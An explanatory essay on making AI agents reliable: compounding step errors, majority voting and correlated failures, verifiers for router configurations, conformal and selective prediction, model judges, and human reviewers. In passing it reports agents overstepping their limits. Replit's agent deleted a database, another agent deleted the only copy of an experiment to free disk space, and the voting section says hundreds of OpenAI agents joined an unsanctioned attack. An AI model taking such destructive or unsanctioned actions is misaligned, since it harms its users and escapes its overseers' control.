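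The paper also relies on synthetic tasks, and many of its models are old, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. It uses an average success rate of 0.61 per step to predict 42 percent success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 percent.

Its results on one task are better evidence for a rising hazard. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the stronger models, succeeded in 87 percent of runs with eight steps and 13 percent with 16. If the hazard were constant, it would have succeeded in 76 percent of the 16-step runs. The figures seem to rest on only about 15 runs at each length, but such a large drop is unlikely to be chance. It shows that some models have a breaking point on some tasks, but doesn't show that agents in general do.

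### How a falling hazard fits with errors that cluster

METR's curves compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. The "hazard" in these curves describes how success changes from one set of tasks to another, so it can fall even if errors within each run lead to more errors. Hamilton's result therefore does not mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

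The tasks also differ in difficulty, as Ord pointed out before Hamilton's analysis. Suppose an agent has a constant 5 percent chance of failing per hour on half of its tasks and a constant 50 percent chance on the other half. Over the first hour, 27.5 percent of all runs fail. Over the second hour, 20.5 percent of the remaining runs fail, and over the fourth, 11 percent. The failure rate falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the remaining runs, even though the agent has not improved or recovered from any errors.

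METR's results show that GPT-5's chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, six attempts would all have ended the same way on only 3 percent of tasks.

Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. If METR lists a two-hour task as taking six hours, agents will seem better at six-hour tasks than they are. The reverse error makes them look worse at short tasks. Both errors flatten the curve, which makes the hazard appear to fall. When METR tried to correct for this, the Weibull estimates for Opus 4.6 moved closer together, to 6 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent reliability and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80 percent. By the formula above, that raises k from about 0.5 to 0.66. METR warns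 against relying on the corrected numbers, but they suggest that noise explains only part of the apparent decline.

It also matters whether the hazard is measured per hour or per step. A task that takes a person 16 times as long may not require 16 times as many decisions from an agent, since the person may spend hours reading or typing. Suppose the number of risky steps grows as the length of the task to the power 0.7. A 16-hour task then has about seven times as many risky steps as a one-hour task. If each step carries the same independent risk, the success rate follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.7. The hazard can therefore fall per hour even if it is constant per step, which is what the simple multiplication rule assumes.

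Selection distorts the records of individual runs too. Failing agents often keep trying, which lengthens the run and makes the first fault appear relatively earlier. For example, a job of 20 operations can turn into 80, so a fault at the tenth operation appears an eighth of the way through instead of halfway. In the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the first fault typically appeared 18 percent of the way through, but this does not necessarily mean that agents are most at risk early on.

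Clustering can help explain why long runs succeed more often than independent errors would allow. At the rates Rahman and colleagues found for software, about 4.8 percent of steps are wrong on average. If those errors were independent, only 25 percent of 28-step runs would have none. But the chance of a wrong step after a correct one is 3 percent, so about 43 percent of runs have no errors. The other runs each have more errors than they would if errors were independent, which makes them harder to rescue.

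### What data would settle it

The best test would lengthen a task and keep everything else as similar as possible. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) begins to do this. It measures a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so a short task doesn't count as long just because an agent wastes 50 actions on it. Buying headphones for under $200 on a shopping site, for example, takes eight actions. The paper lengthens tasks by adding steps that the agent can't skip, or by joining several tasks together.

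This design could distinguish the main theories. Suppose an agent completes a short task 99 percent of the time, and researchers make the task 16 times as long by adding steps of the same difficulty. If errors are independent and the agent does not recover from them, it should complete the long version 85 percent of the time. A Weibull curve with k at 0.7 predicts 93 percent. A few hundred runs of the long version would be enough to tell these two predictions apart, provided the researchers had first measured the short version accurately.

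To measure recovery, researchers could copy a real agent's run at its midpoint, plant a mistake in one copy, and let both continue. The difference in success would show the harm done by the mistake, separately from the difficulty of the task. Repeating this with and without the earlier history would show how much of the harm comes from self-conditioning. The results would probably differ between software repair, where tests expose mistakes, and work with no such checks. *The Horizon Gap* lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, so a firm that needs a reliability figure would have to run these tests on its own tasks.

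## Whether copies can outvote each other's errors

A firm whose agent gets 99 percent of steps right could run three copies at every step and use whichever answer at least two of them give. Unlike a retry, a vote can work even if nothing detects the error, because the other two copies outvote one that errs alone.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines in which every part sometimes gives the wrong output. He showed that if the parts fail independently and not too often, a designer can in principle make the whole machine err as rarely as desired by duplicating the parts and repeatedly taking the majority of their outputs.

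The simplest case is a two-of-three vote. If each copy is wrong with probability e, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3e²(1 − e), and the chance that all three are wrong is e³. The vote therefore fails with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

If three copies are each 99 percent reliable and fail independently, their majority vote is 99.97 percent reliable. With five copies, the vote fails about once in 100,000 times. An agent that takes a three-way vote at each of 100 steps would finish 97 percent of its tasks without an error, compared with 37 percent for a single copy.

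Outvoting errors this way assumes that the voter, the component that compares the copies' outputs, never errs. If the voter is wrong 1 percent of the time, the whole system is no more reliable than a single copy that works 99 percent of the time. Von Neumann proposed duplicating the voters too, and carrying each signal on a bundle of wires so that no single part decided the outcome. Most engineers instead try to make the voter too simple to go wrong.

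### Errors that all copies share

The assumption that copies fail independently is much harder to satisfy. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a fault, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did. Engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each copy's errors strikes all the copies at once and the rest are independent. A two-of-three vote then fails with probability

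$$P \approx \beta e + 3\left[(1-\beta)e\right]^2$$

If each copy fails 1 percent of the time and 30 percent of those failures are shared by all the copies, a majority vote fails about 0.3 percent of the time, whether there are three copies or five. Nearly all of those failures come from the shared errors. No number of copies can bring the failure rate below the rate of shared errors, so copies that are 99 percent reliable can form a system that is 99.99 percent reliable only if they share no more than 1 percent of their errors.

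### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification to try to avoid shared faults, and a voter compares the results. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th version, which had already been through several million tests.

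Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But some inputs made as many as eight programs fail at once, and the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently with 99 percent confidence.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give average failure rates of 0.07 percent for one version and 0.004 percent for groups of three. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the errors had been independent, voting would have made failures more than 450 times rarer. The observed reduction corresponds to a β of about 6 percent in the beta-factor model.

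Knight and Leveson were mainly answering Algirdas Avižienis, a leading supporter of the method and later a co-author of the taxonomy of failures, and his former students. As Knight and Leveson quote them, these critics blamed the student programmers' casual way of working and the small number of acceptance tests. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

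Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can cause failures on the same input. In their own programs, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code had done so. The critics had published no failure rates for their six programs, so nobody could tell whether they failed independently. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a process close to the critics' own, also found that the programs did not fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce correlated failures.

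A stronger criticism is that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the versions were wrong, even if their answers differed. In some systems, disagreement is harmless. Swedish railways, for example, ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if the results differed, so only matching errors could mislead a train driver. But a missile defence system still fails if its versions don't reach a majority.

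Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger argument about independence, but their figures also support voting. In the NASA study, groups of three versions failed about a thirtieth as often as single versions. A seventeenfold or thirtyfold improvement is useful for many purposes, but it cannot justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. Showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours would take about as long as testing one program to the same standard.

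Cost also limited the method, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models write programs cheaply. If one model writes every version, the versions may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Voting inside a router

Routers are well suited to voting because several independently written routing programs already exist. Keller, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Virtually Eliminating Router Bugs*, built a router that runs several of them side by side. A layer of software gives each program a copy of every incoming message, compares the routes they choose, and passes on the majority's choice. The voting software has only 514 lines of code, so it is unlikely to contain many bugs.

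Correct programs may disagree briefly while they work out a new route, so the voter has to wait before it treats a difference as a fault. The delay is small. On an ordinary computer, running three copies increased the time to install a new route by 1.7 percent, and five copies by 4.6 percent. If the voter lets a bad route through, it can overwrite the route later, which is not possible for many other kinds of output.

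To see whether real programs share bugs, Keller and colleagues triggered nine known bugs in one program, XORP, and gave the same inputs to another, Quagga. They also tested Quagga's bugs on XORP, and found no shared bugs in either direction. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if 28 percent of XORP's bugs also affected Quagga, there would be about a 5 percent chance of finding none in a sample of nine. Different versions of the same program are less independent. Automated checks suggested that two releases of Quagga shared a quarter of their bugs.

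The paper also reports very low fault rates for the whole router, but these rates come from deliberately injected bugs, so they don't show how often real programs would fail together. The design doesn't protect against a shared fault in the input. Three correct programs that receive the same false announcement from a neighbouring network will probably all accept it.

### Two paths through one tunnel

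Networks can also send two copies of each packet by separate paths. If each path lost 0.42 percent of packets and the losses were independent, both copies would be lost only about 0.002 percent of the time. Andersen, Snoeren and Balakrishnan (2003), in *Best-Path vs. Multi-Path Overlay Routing*, tried this for 14 days between 30 computers, mostly in the United States. They sent one copy directly and the other through a randomly chosen third computer. Loss fell only from 0.42 to 0.26 percent.

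When two packets were sent by different routes and the first was lost, the second was also lost 60 percent of the time, hardly better than the 70 percent for two packets sent back to back on the same path. The two routes often shared equipment, especially the link between a computer and its provider. Even separate companies' cables may run side by side. In 2001, a train derailment in a Baltimore tunnel disrupted at least four big American networks.

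Andersen and colleagues warn that their computers don't represent the whole Internet. Google's rerouting among its own parallel paths removed a far larger share of the failures. Sending duplicates works well only where the paths are really separate, and a map of the routes may not show whether they are.

### Models that agree on the wrong answer

Copies of one language model share everything they learned in training, so a vote can cancel only the errors that vary from run to run. GPT-5.5 apparently failed two or three of the Princeton group's 26 airline tasks on every attempt, and a vote among its runs would not have corrected those failures. Copies can also misbehave together. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one unsanctioned attack.

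Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Picking at random among the wrong answers would have given 13 and 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Voting among better models may therefore be less effective at correcting the errors that remain.

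These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so they are not values of β. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 percent of questions and, when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If their errors coincide only by chance, they give the same wrong answer on 0.6 percent of questions. If half of each model's errors fall on questions the other also gets wrong, the figure is 3 percent.

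Faulty tests also inflate the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed. Some apparent shared errors may therefore be correct answers that were scored as wrong.

### A million moves without an error

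The best result for voting so far comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, made every move correctly.

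A separate call to the model chose each move. The call received the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, and both became the input for the next call. No call received the earlier history, so past mistakes could not lead to more.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

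$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For calls that are right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34 percent |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99 percent |

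Four or five calls per move would be enough for a component that is 99 percent reliable to complete a million-step task. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on only about one in 1,000 moves when its answers were of normal length, and a lead of three votes was enough.

The errors were not quite independent. In an early check, two runs over 10,000 sampled moves had no errors in common. But at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check could easily have missed some overlap. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong more often than chance would explain, until the researchers discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which were signs that the model had become confused.

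One move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper reproduces, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and moved the wrong disk. Two of these answers chose the same wrong disk but recorded the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate answers. The correct answer pulled ahead partly because the errors didn't match exactly.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. It came already divided into tiny steps, each with exactly one right answer, and the current position contained everything the next call needed. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and choose the required voting lead before paying for the full run. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle in a few lines, but they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known plan. They leave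 open how to apply the method when the model has to find the plan itself.

### When more votes make it worse

Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where this condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping. The researchers again supplied the strategy and called the model separately for each move. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14 to 76 percent. With 12, the model succeeded only 16 percent of the time even with voting, because it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard moves.

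Suppose a model is always right on 167 of the 168 moves in that puzzle and right 40 percent of the time on the other one, an average of 99.6 percent per move. If it always gives the same wrong answer when it errs on that move, requiring a larger lead in votes makes that answer more likely to win. A required lead of three votes lowers the model's success rate on the move from 40 to 23 percent, and a lead of ten lowers it to 2 percent.

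The hard moves differed a good deal between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that mixing models could help. This seems at odds with the high agreement that Kim and colleagues found, although choosing a move and answering an exam question are quite different tasks. In their own tests, Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, since a bad move often leads to an obvious contradiction later. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces to 56 percent.

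These two puzzles help to explain a disappointment that the computer scientist Boaz Barak described when ChatGPT still spent about as much effort on a joke as on medical advice. Some algorithms use random choices and are right only two thirds of the time. Running one k times and taking the most common answer makes the error shrink exponentially with k, so very high reliability is cheap. Barak pointed out that neural networks had shown nothing like this. When developers spent k times as much computation on them, the error fell only in proportion to

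$$k^{-\alpha}$$

with α below 1. If α were one half, cutting errors to a tenth would take 100 times the computation. He expected larger models to become more reliable, but called progress very slow compared with what people would want.

Someone replied that people are unreliable too, and that they get important things right by taking more care, consulting each other and setting up procedures. Barak agreed that models would probably learn to put more effort into what mattered, as many now do, but he knew of no way to make the required effort grow as slowly as it does for randomized algorithms. Meyerson and colleagues have since achieved that on one puzzle. Repetition quickly removes a randomized algorithm's errors because the algorithm is right more often than not on every input. A language model may be right on most inputs but consistently wrong on the rest, and repetition doesn't correct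 those consistent errors.

### What to measure

A firm can find out whether voting would remove its system's errors by running the copies several times on the same sample of real cases, using correct answers that somebody has checked independently. The share of cases in which the most common answer is wrong is the error rate that would remain after any number of votes. The firm can't use agreement between the copies as the answer key, because that would hide the errors they share.

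*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers from two different models in which at least one is wrong, and calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. If each model errs 1 percent of the time and β is 30 percent, this share is about 18 percent. The paper then compares the share with the one expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models give matching wrong answers to the same question.

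By the 3/n rule, showing that a vote is 99.99 percent reliable takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. Measuring β instead takes about as many cases. To conclude that β is below 1 percent, the firm needs to see about 300 errors from one copy, none of them shared, and a copy that errs 1 percent of the time makes that many in about 30,000 cases. Showing that a vote is not reliable enough can take far fewer. If all the copies give the same wrong answer on three of 1,000 cases, the vote is almost certainly less than 99.99 percent reliable.

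## Whether errors can be caught before they do harm

A vote fails when most of the copies give the same wrong answer. A separate check may still catch that error, because it only has to recognise a wrong answer, not find the right one. If a system errs with probability e and the check catches a share d of the errors, the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through is

$$e(1-d)$$

If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, a check that catches 90 percent of errors lets through one wrong output in 1,000. The check prevents harm only if it runs before the output takes effect. A check that ran after Replit's agent had deleted the database would have detected the deletion too late to prevent it.

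Checks also reject correct outputs. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the check rejects, a the cost of dealing with one alarm, and c the cost of an error that gets through. Leaving aside the cost of running the check, the average gain per output is

$$edc - a\,[\,ed + (1-e)f\,]$$

Suppose 1 percent of a system's outputs are wrong, and a check catches 90 percent of the errors but also flags 5 percent of the correct outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, the check raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones. At $5 each, handling them costs $2,925. Catching those 90 errors saves $90,000 if each would have cost $1,000, but only $1,800 if each would have cost $20, which is less than the cost of handling the alarms. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a check that rejects every output also catches every error.

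### Exact checks

Some checks catch every error of a certain kind. Before searching a slow disk for a record, for example, many databases check for its key, such as a customer number, in a Bloom filter, a compact array of bits in memory. To add a key, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the array, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a key, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the key was never added. If all are 1, the key is probably there, though other keys may have set those bits. A Bloom filter can therefore cause a needless disk search (a false positive), but it never reports a stored record as missing (a false negative).

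*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) proposed saving memory with a learned model that recognises patterns in the stored keys. The model will wrongly reject some of these keys, so the database's builders run the trained model on all of them and put the rejected ones into a small ordinary Bloom filter. A lookup checks this filter whenever the model rejects a key, so there are no false negatives, however bad the model is.

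In a learned Bloom filter, a backup filter holds the keys the model misses, so a bad model only wastes memory. According to *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020), if the model recognises half the keys, the backup can be about half the size of a full Bloom filter. For a million keys and 1 percent false positives, a full filter takes about 1.2 megabytes, so such a model saves memory only if it takes less than about 0.6 megabytes. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) applies the same idea to a structure that returns a value for each key, with a backup table for the keys the model misses.

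Kraska and colleagues' learned index works in a similar way. A model predicts each key's position in a sorted set of records, and the builders measure its largest error over all the stored keys. If that error is 100 positions and the model predicts position 40,000, the record must lie between 39,900 and 40,100, and a binary search of that range takes about eight comparisons. Where the model is too inaccurate, the builders can use a conventional index instead.

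Distribution shift does not break these guarantees, though it can make the filter less efficient. If users start looking up unfamiliar keys that the database doesn't hold, the model may accept many of them and cause needless disk searches. New records can break the guarantees unless the builders test each new key and add it to the backup if the model rejects it. Like the final check on a copied file, the method depends on having the right answers in advance. That isn't possible for an airline's agent, because nobody can list every refund request it will receive.

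### Dividing traffic and configuring routers

In networks, the need for a check depends on what the model controls. Traffic engineering is deciding how much traffic to send along each of several paths. Operators usually recalculate the split every few minutes, and the calculation is slow for a large network. *Teal* (Xu et al., 2023) trains a model to do it much faster. The model only divides traffic among paths that the operator has already worked out.

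Suppose two such paths can each carry 10 gigabits per second and the network has 12 to send. An even split fits. If the model puts 11 on one path, that path is overloaded by 1 gigabit per second, about 8 percent of the traffic, until the next recalculation. Some packets arrive late or need resending, but both paths still lead to the destination. The mistake wastes capacity, and ordinary software can limit the waste by capping the load on each path.

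Operators have been slow to trust learned tools with more than this. Gupta, Durairajan and Willinger wrote in *Special Issue on The ACM SIGMETRICS Workshop on Measurements for Self-Driving Networks*, after a 2023 workshop on self-managing networks, that many such tools were not ready for production and lacked assurance of safety.

Errors in a router's configuration are more dangerous. This file of commands sets the router's addresses, its protocols, and the routes it accepts and passes on, so a single bad line can cut off a network. In October 2021, a command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. Janardhan (2021) explains in *More details about the October 4 outage* that the company had a program to block such commands, but a bug in it let this one through. The outage also disabled the tools engineers would normally have used to repair it.

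*What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to pair a language model with a configuration verifier, a program that works out how a network would behave under a given configuration and compares this with what its operators want. GPT-4 did badly by itself. One draft was supposed to block routes carrying any one of four tags but blocked only those carrying all four. The researchers fed the verifier's error messages back to GPT-4 as automatically generated prompts, which they pasted in by hand because they had no automatic access to the model. Translating one configuration between two manufacturers' formats took about 20 of these prompts and two written by a person, and configuring seven routers took 12 and two. Both jobs ended with configurations that passed the verifier, although GPT-4 sometimes reintroduced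 errors it had already fixed.

Newer models do better on small networks, even without a verifier. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (Politis, 2026) gave three free chatbots one attempt each at configuring six routers. GPT-5.3 got every route right. Gemini 3 Flash left four routers each missing four of the six routes they needed, because it passed routes between two protocols in only one direction. Mistral Medium 3 left all six routers each missing five of the six routes they needed. One attempt per model is not enough to establish an error rate. The scoring also assumes that models add no false routes, which are the errors that spread furthest.

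Large networks are much harder to repair. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, planted faults in networks of 20 to 754 routers and asked nine models to repair them in a single attempt. In 25.5 percent of the 231 cases, the best model, GPT-5.2, fully repaired the network without breaking anything else. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed less on average but also broke less.

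The researchers graded the repairs with Batfish, a widely used verifier, and concluded that a verifier should check every repair before anyone applies it. By the benchmark's own standard, this check would have blocked all the failed repairs, leaving the network no worse than before. But it would have needed the same list of properties each network should have, about 12,700 on average, that was used for grading. The researchers extracted that list from a correct version of the configuration, which an operator may not have.

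### What happens with a check in the loop

A verifier can be useful without checking everything that makes an answer correct. In *Can You Check That?*, Masood and Nofal (2026) wrote short programs that test a condition every correct answer must meet. For example, if an operator asks for Geneva to reach a block of addresses, the resulting rule must not mention a block that wasn't in the request. An answer that fails the test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain other errors.

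Seven small models, which an operator can run on its own computers, proposed the answers. The system sent a case to GPT-5.5 if the answer failed the test or the small models disagreed too much.

| Task | Wrong among answers that passed the test | Cases sent to GPT-5.5 | Final accuracy | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find contradictory requests | 0 percent | 16 percent | 98.6 percent | 100 percent |
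| Turn requests into rules | 5.6 percent | 17 percent | 93.8 percent | 99.2 percent |
| Summarise one type of log | 14.4 percent | 7 percent | 91.7 percent | 98.7 percent |
| Summarise another type | 30.0 percent | 42 percent | 87.7 percent | 91.7 percent |

GPT-5.5 was more accurate by itself on all four tasks, so the benefit here is lower cost and less confidential data leaving the company. In the first row, the test rejected every answer that overlooked an explicit contradiction, yet 1.4 percent of the final answers were still wrong. Most of these were probably false claims of a contradiction, which the test cannot refute.

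In Hè and Apostolaki (2026), *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, a language model writes general rules about how a network behaves, and a second component searches the network's own records for evidence against each rule. An ordinary logic program then uses the surviving rules to answer operators' questions. The rules matched 97.4 percent of the behaviour held back for testing, compared with 41 percent without the search for counterevidence. The search also caught 48 of 50 wrong rules that the researchers had planted. These results are preliminary and come from an emulated network of 515 devices.

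### What a configuration verifier cannot check

A verifier cannot check whether the operator asked for the right thing. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote every rule for a small test network correctly at the first attempt, but that the difficulty was where to put the rules. A router applies the first matching rule in a list. Suppose a new rule accepts routes with a certain tag, and an old one rejects routes that have crossed a certain network. The router accepts a route that matches both if the new rule comes first, and rejects it if the old rule does. The new rule is correct in either case, and only the operator knows which outcome is right.

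Such conflicts are common. At a large cloud company, 69 of 237 access lists (rules about which packets to let through) contained overlapping rules, and 48 of those had more than 20 overlaps. The researchers' program finds a route that two placements of a rule would treat differently and prompts the operator to choose between the results. By halving the possible placements with each question, it could place a rule among 100 overlapping ones in about seven questions, although the prototype only offers the top or bottom of the list.

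In the same system, GPT-4 also writes the formal specification that the verifier uses. If GPT-4 misinterprets the request, the same mistake may appear in both the rule and the specification, and the verifier will miss it because the two match. The operator therefore has to read the specification, which is manageable for one rule at a time.

The verifier may also be wrong about the network. Hè and Apostolaki note that tools like Batfish rely on handwritten programs to interpret each manufacturer's commands, and that a mistake in one becomes a silent error in every answer. Protogeros and colleagues checked each network only in its normal state, so a repair could pass and still fail when a link goes down. Checking the configuration files would not necessarily have revealed the hardware incompatibility that L3Harris blamed for grounding American flights. *NetConfArena* (2026) notes that a network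 may not behave correctly even if a router accepts a command.

### Letting the model abstain

If no exact check exists, a model can pass doubtful cases to a person. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to choose the threshold from a sample of cases with known answers, so that the share of wrong answers very probably stays below a chosen limit. In a test on a standard set of photographs, with five guesses allowed for each, the model answered almost 60 percent of cases, and the method guaranteed with 99.9 percent confidence that it would be wrong on at most 2 percent of those.

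The confidence scores must be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, though they do not need to be calibrated. Otherwise, raising the threshold discards right answers as fast as wrong ones. This is a problem for agents, because their stated confidence on open-ended tasks often does not distinguish failed attempts from successful ones.

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Developers take n cases with known answers and score how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction in each, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

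$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For a new case, the system returns every answer whose score is no higher than the kth lowest score among past cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the past ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The set therefore contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen error rate. With 999 past cases and α at 1 percent, k is 990 and the guarantee is 99 percent. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model returns large sets.

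The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 90 percent of a classifier's photographs show daylight scenes and the rest show night scenes. If its sets contain the right answer for all of the daylight scenes and 90 percent of the night scenes, the average is 99 percent. If night scenes later make up half the photographs, the average falls to 95 percent, and the method does not detect the drop. Selective prediction has the same weakness, since its limit on errors also assumes that new cases resemble the sample.

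Someone who acts on every set that contains a single answer may also be right less than 99 percent of the time. If 500 of 1,000 sets contain one answer and all ten misses are among them, only 98 percent of the single answers are right.

### Models that check other models

Developers can also train a model to recognise mistakes. Rahman and colleagues, whose study found that leading models seldom locate an agent's first mistake, trained a small model called Scout on runs in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They then used Scout to choose the best of several runs at each task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, the success rate rose from 81.8 percent for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2 percent, which removed almost half of the failures. When they used Gemini 3 Flash to choose, the rate was 80.9 percent, no better than a single run.

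On a benchmark of 500 software repairs, the runs Scout chose succeeded 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 75.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.8 percent for a single run of Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gain over the best single agent was therefore only 1.2 points. Choosing among runs also doesn't help when all of them are wrong, because the system still delivers one.

Stopping bad work is harder for a model than ranking several attempts, because a false alarm stops good work. GPT-5.5 caught 98 percent of the failed terminal runs, but its precision and the number of good and bad runs imply that it also flagged about 80 percent of the good ones. On software repairs, it caught 82 percent of the failures and flagged about 55 percent of the good runs.

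Those runs failed about half the time. Suppose a firm used the same judge, with the same error rates, on an agent that is right 99 percent of the time. Of 10,000 jobs, 100 would be wrong. The judge would catch 82 of these and miss 18, but it would also flag about 5,400 correct jobs. Staff would have to review more than half of all jobs, and only 1.5 percent of the flagged jobs would be wrong.

A judge that looks only at the finished work also cannot stop errors that do harm during the run. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions by agents, three quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that had passed. One agent ran out of disk space and made room by deleting the only copy of a long experiment. A simple search for dangerous commands missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions. Preventing such losses requires either checking each risky action before the agent takes it or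 using ordinary software to deny the agent permission.

### People who check machines

A human reviewer is usually the last resort, but people are worse at finding errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30 percent when one in 100 images did. They gave up on each search sooner after seeing many images without a tool.

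Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many of the misses happened because people had got used to pressing the "no" button and pressed it too quickly. Most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because experts doing real work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added known cancer cases to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of them, compared with 12 percent in a test where half of the images showed cancer.

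People also check less carefully once they have come to trust a machine, which psychologists call automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but 33 percent when it stayed constant. In a later review, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

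The same thing happens with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan were given six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored about 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received only sound advice, although both groups had been trained to use AI critically. The trial was small, and errors were far more common than they would be with a 99 percent reliable system.

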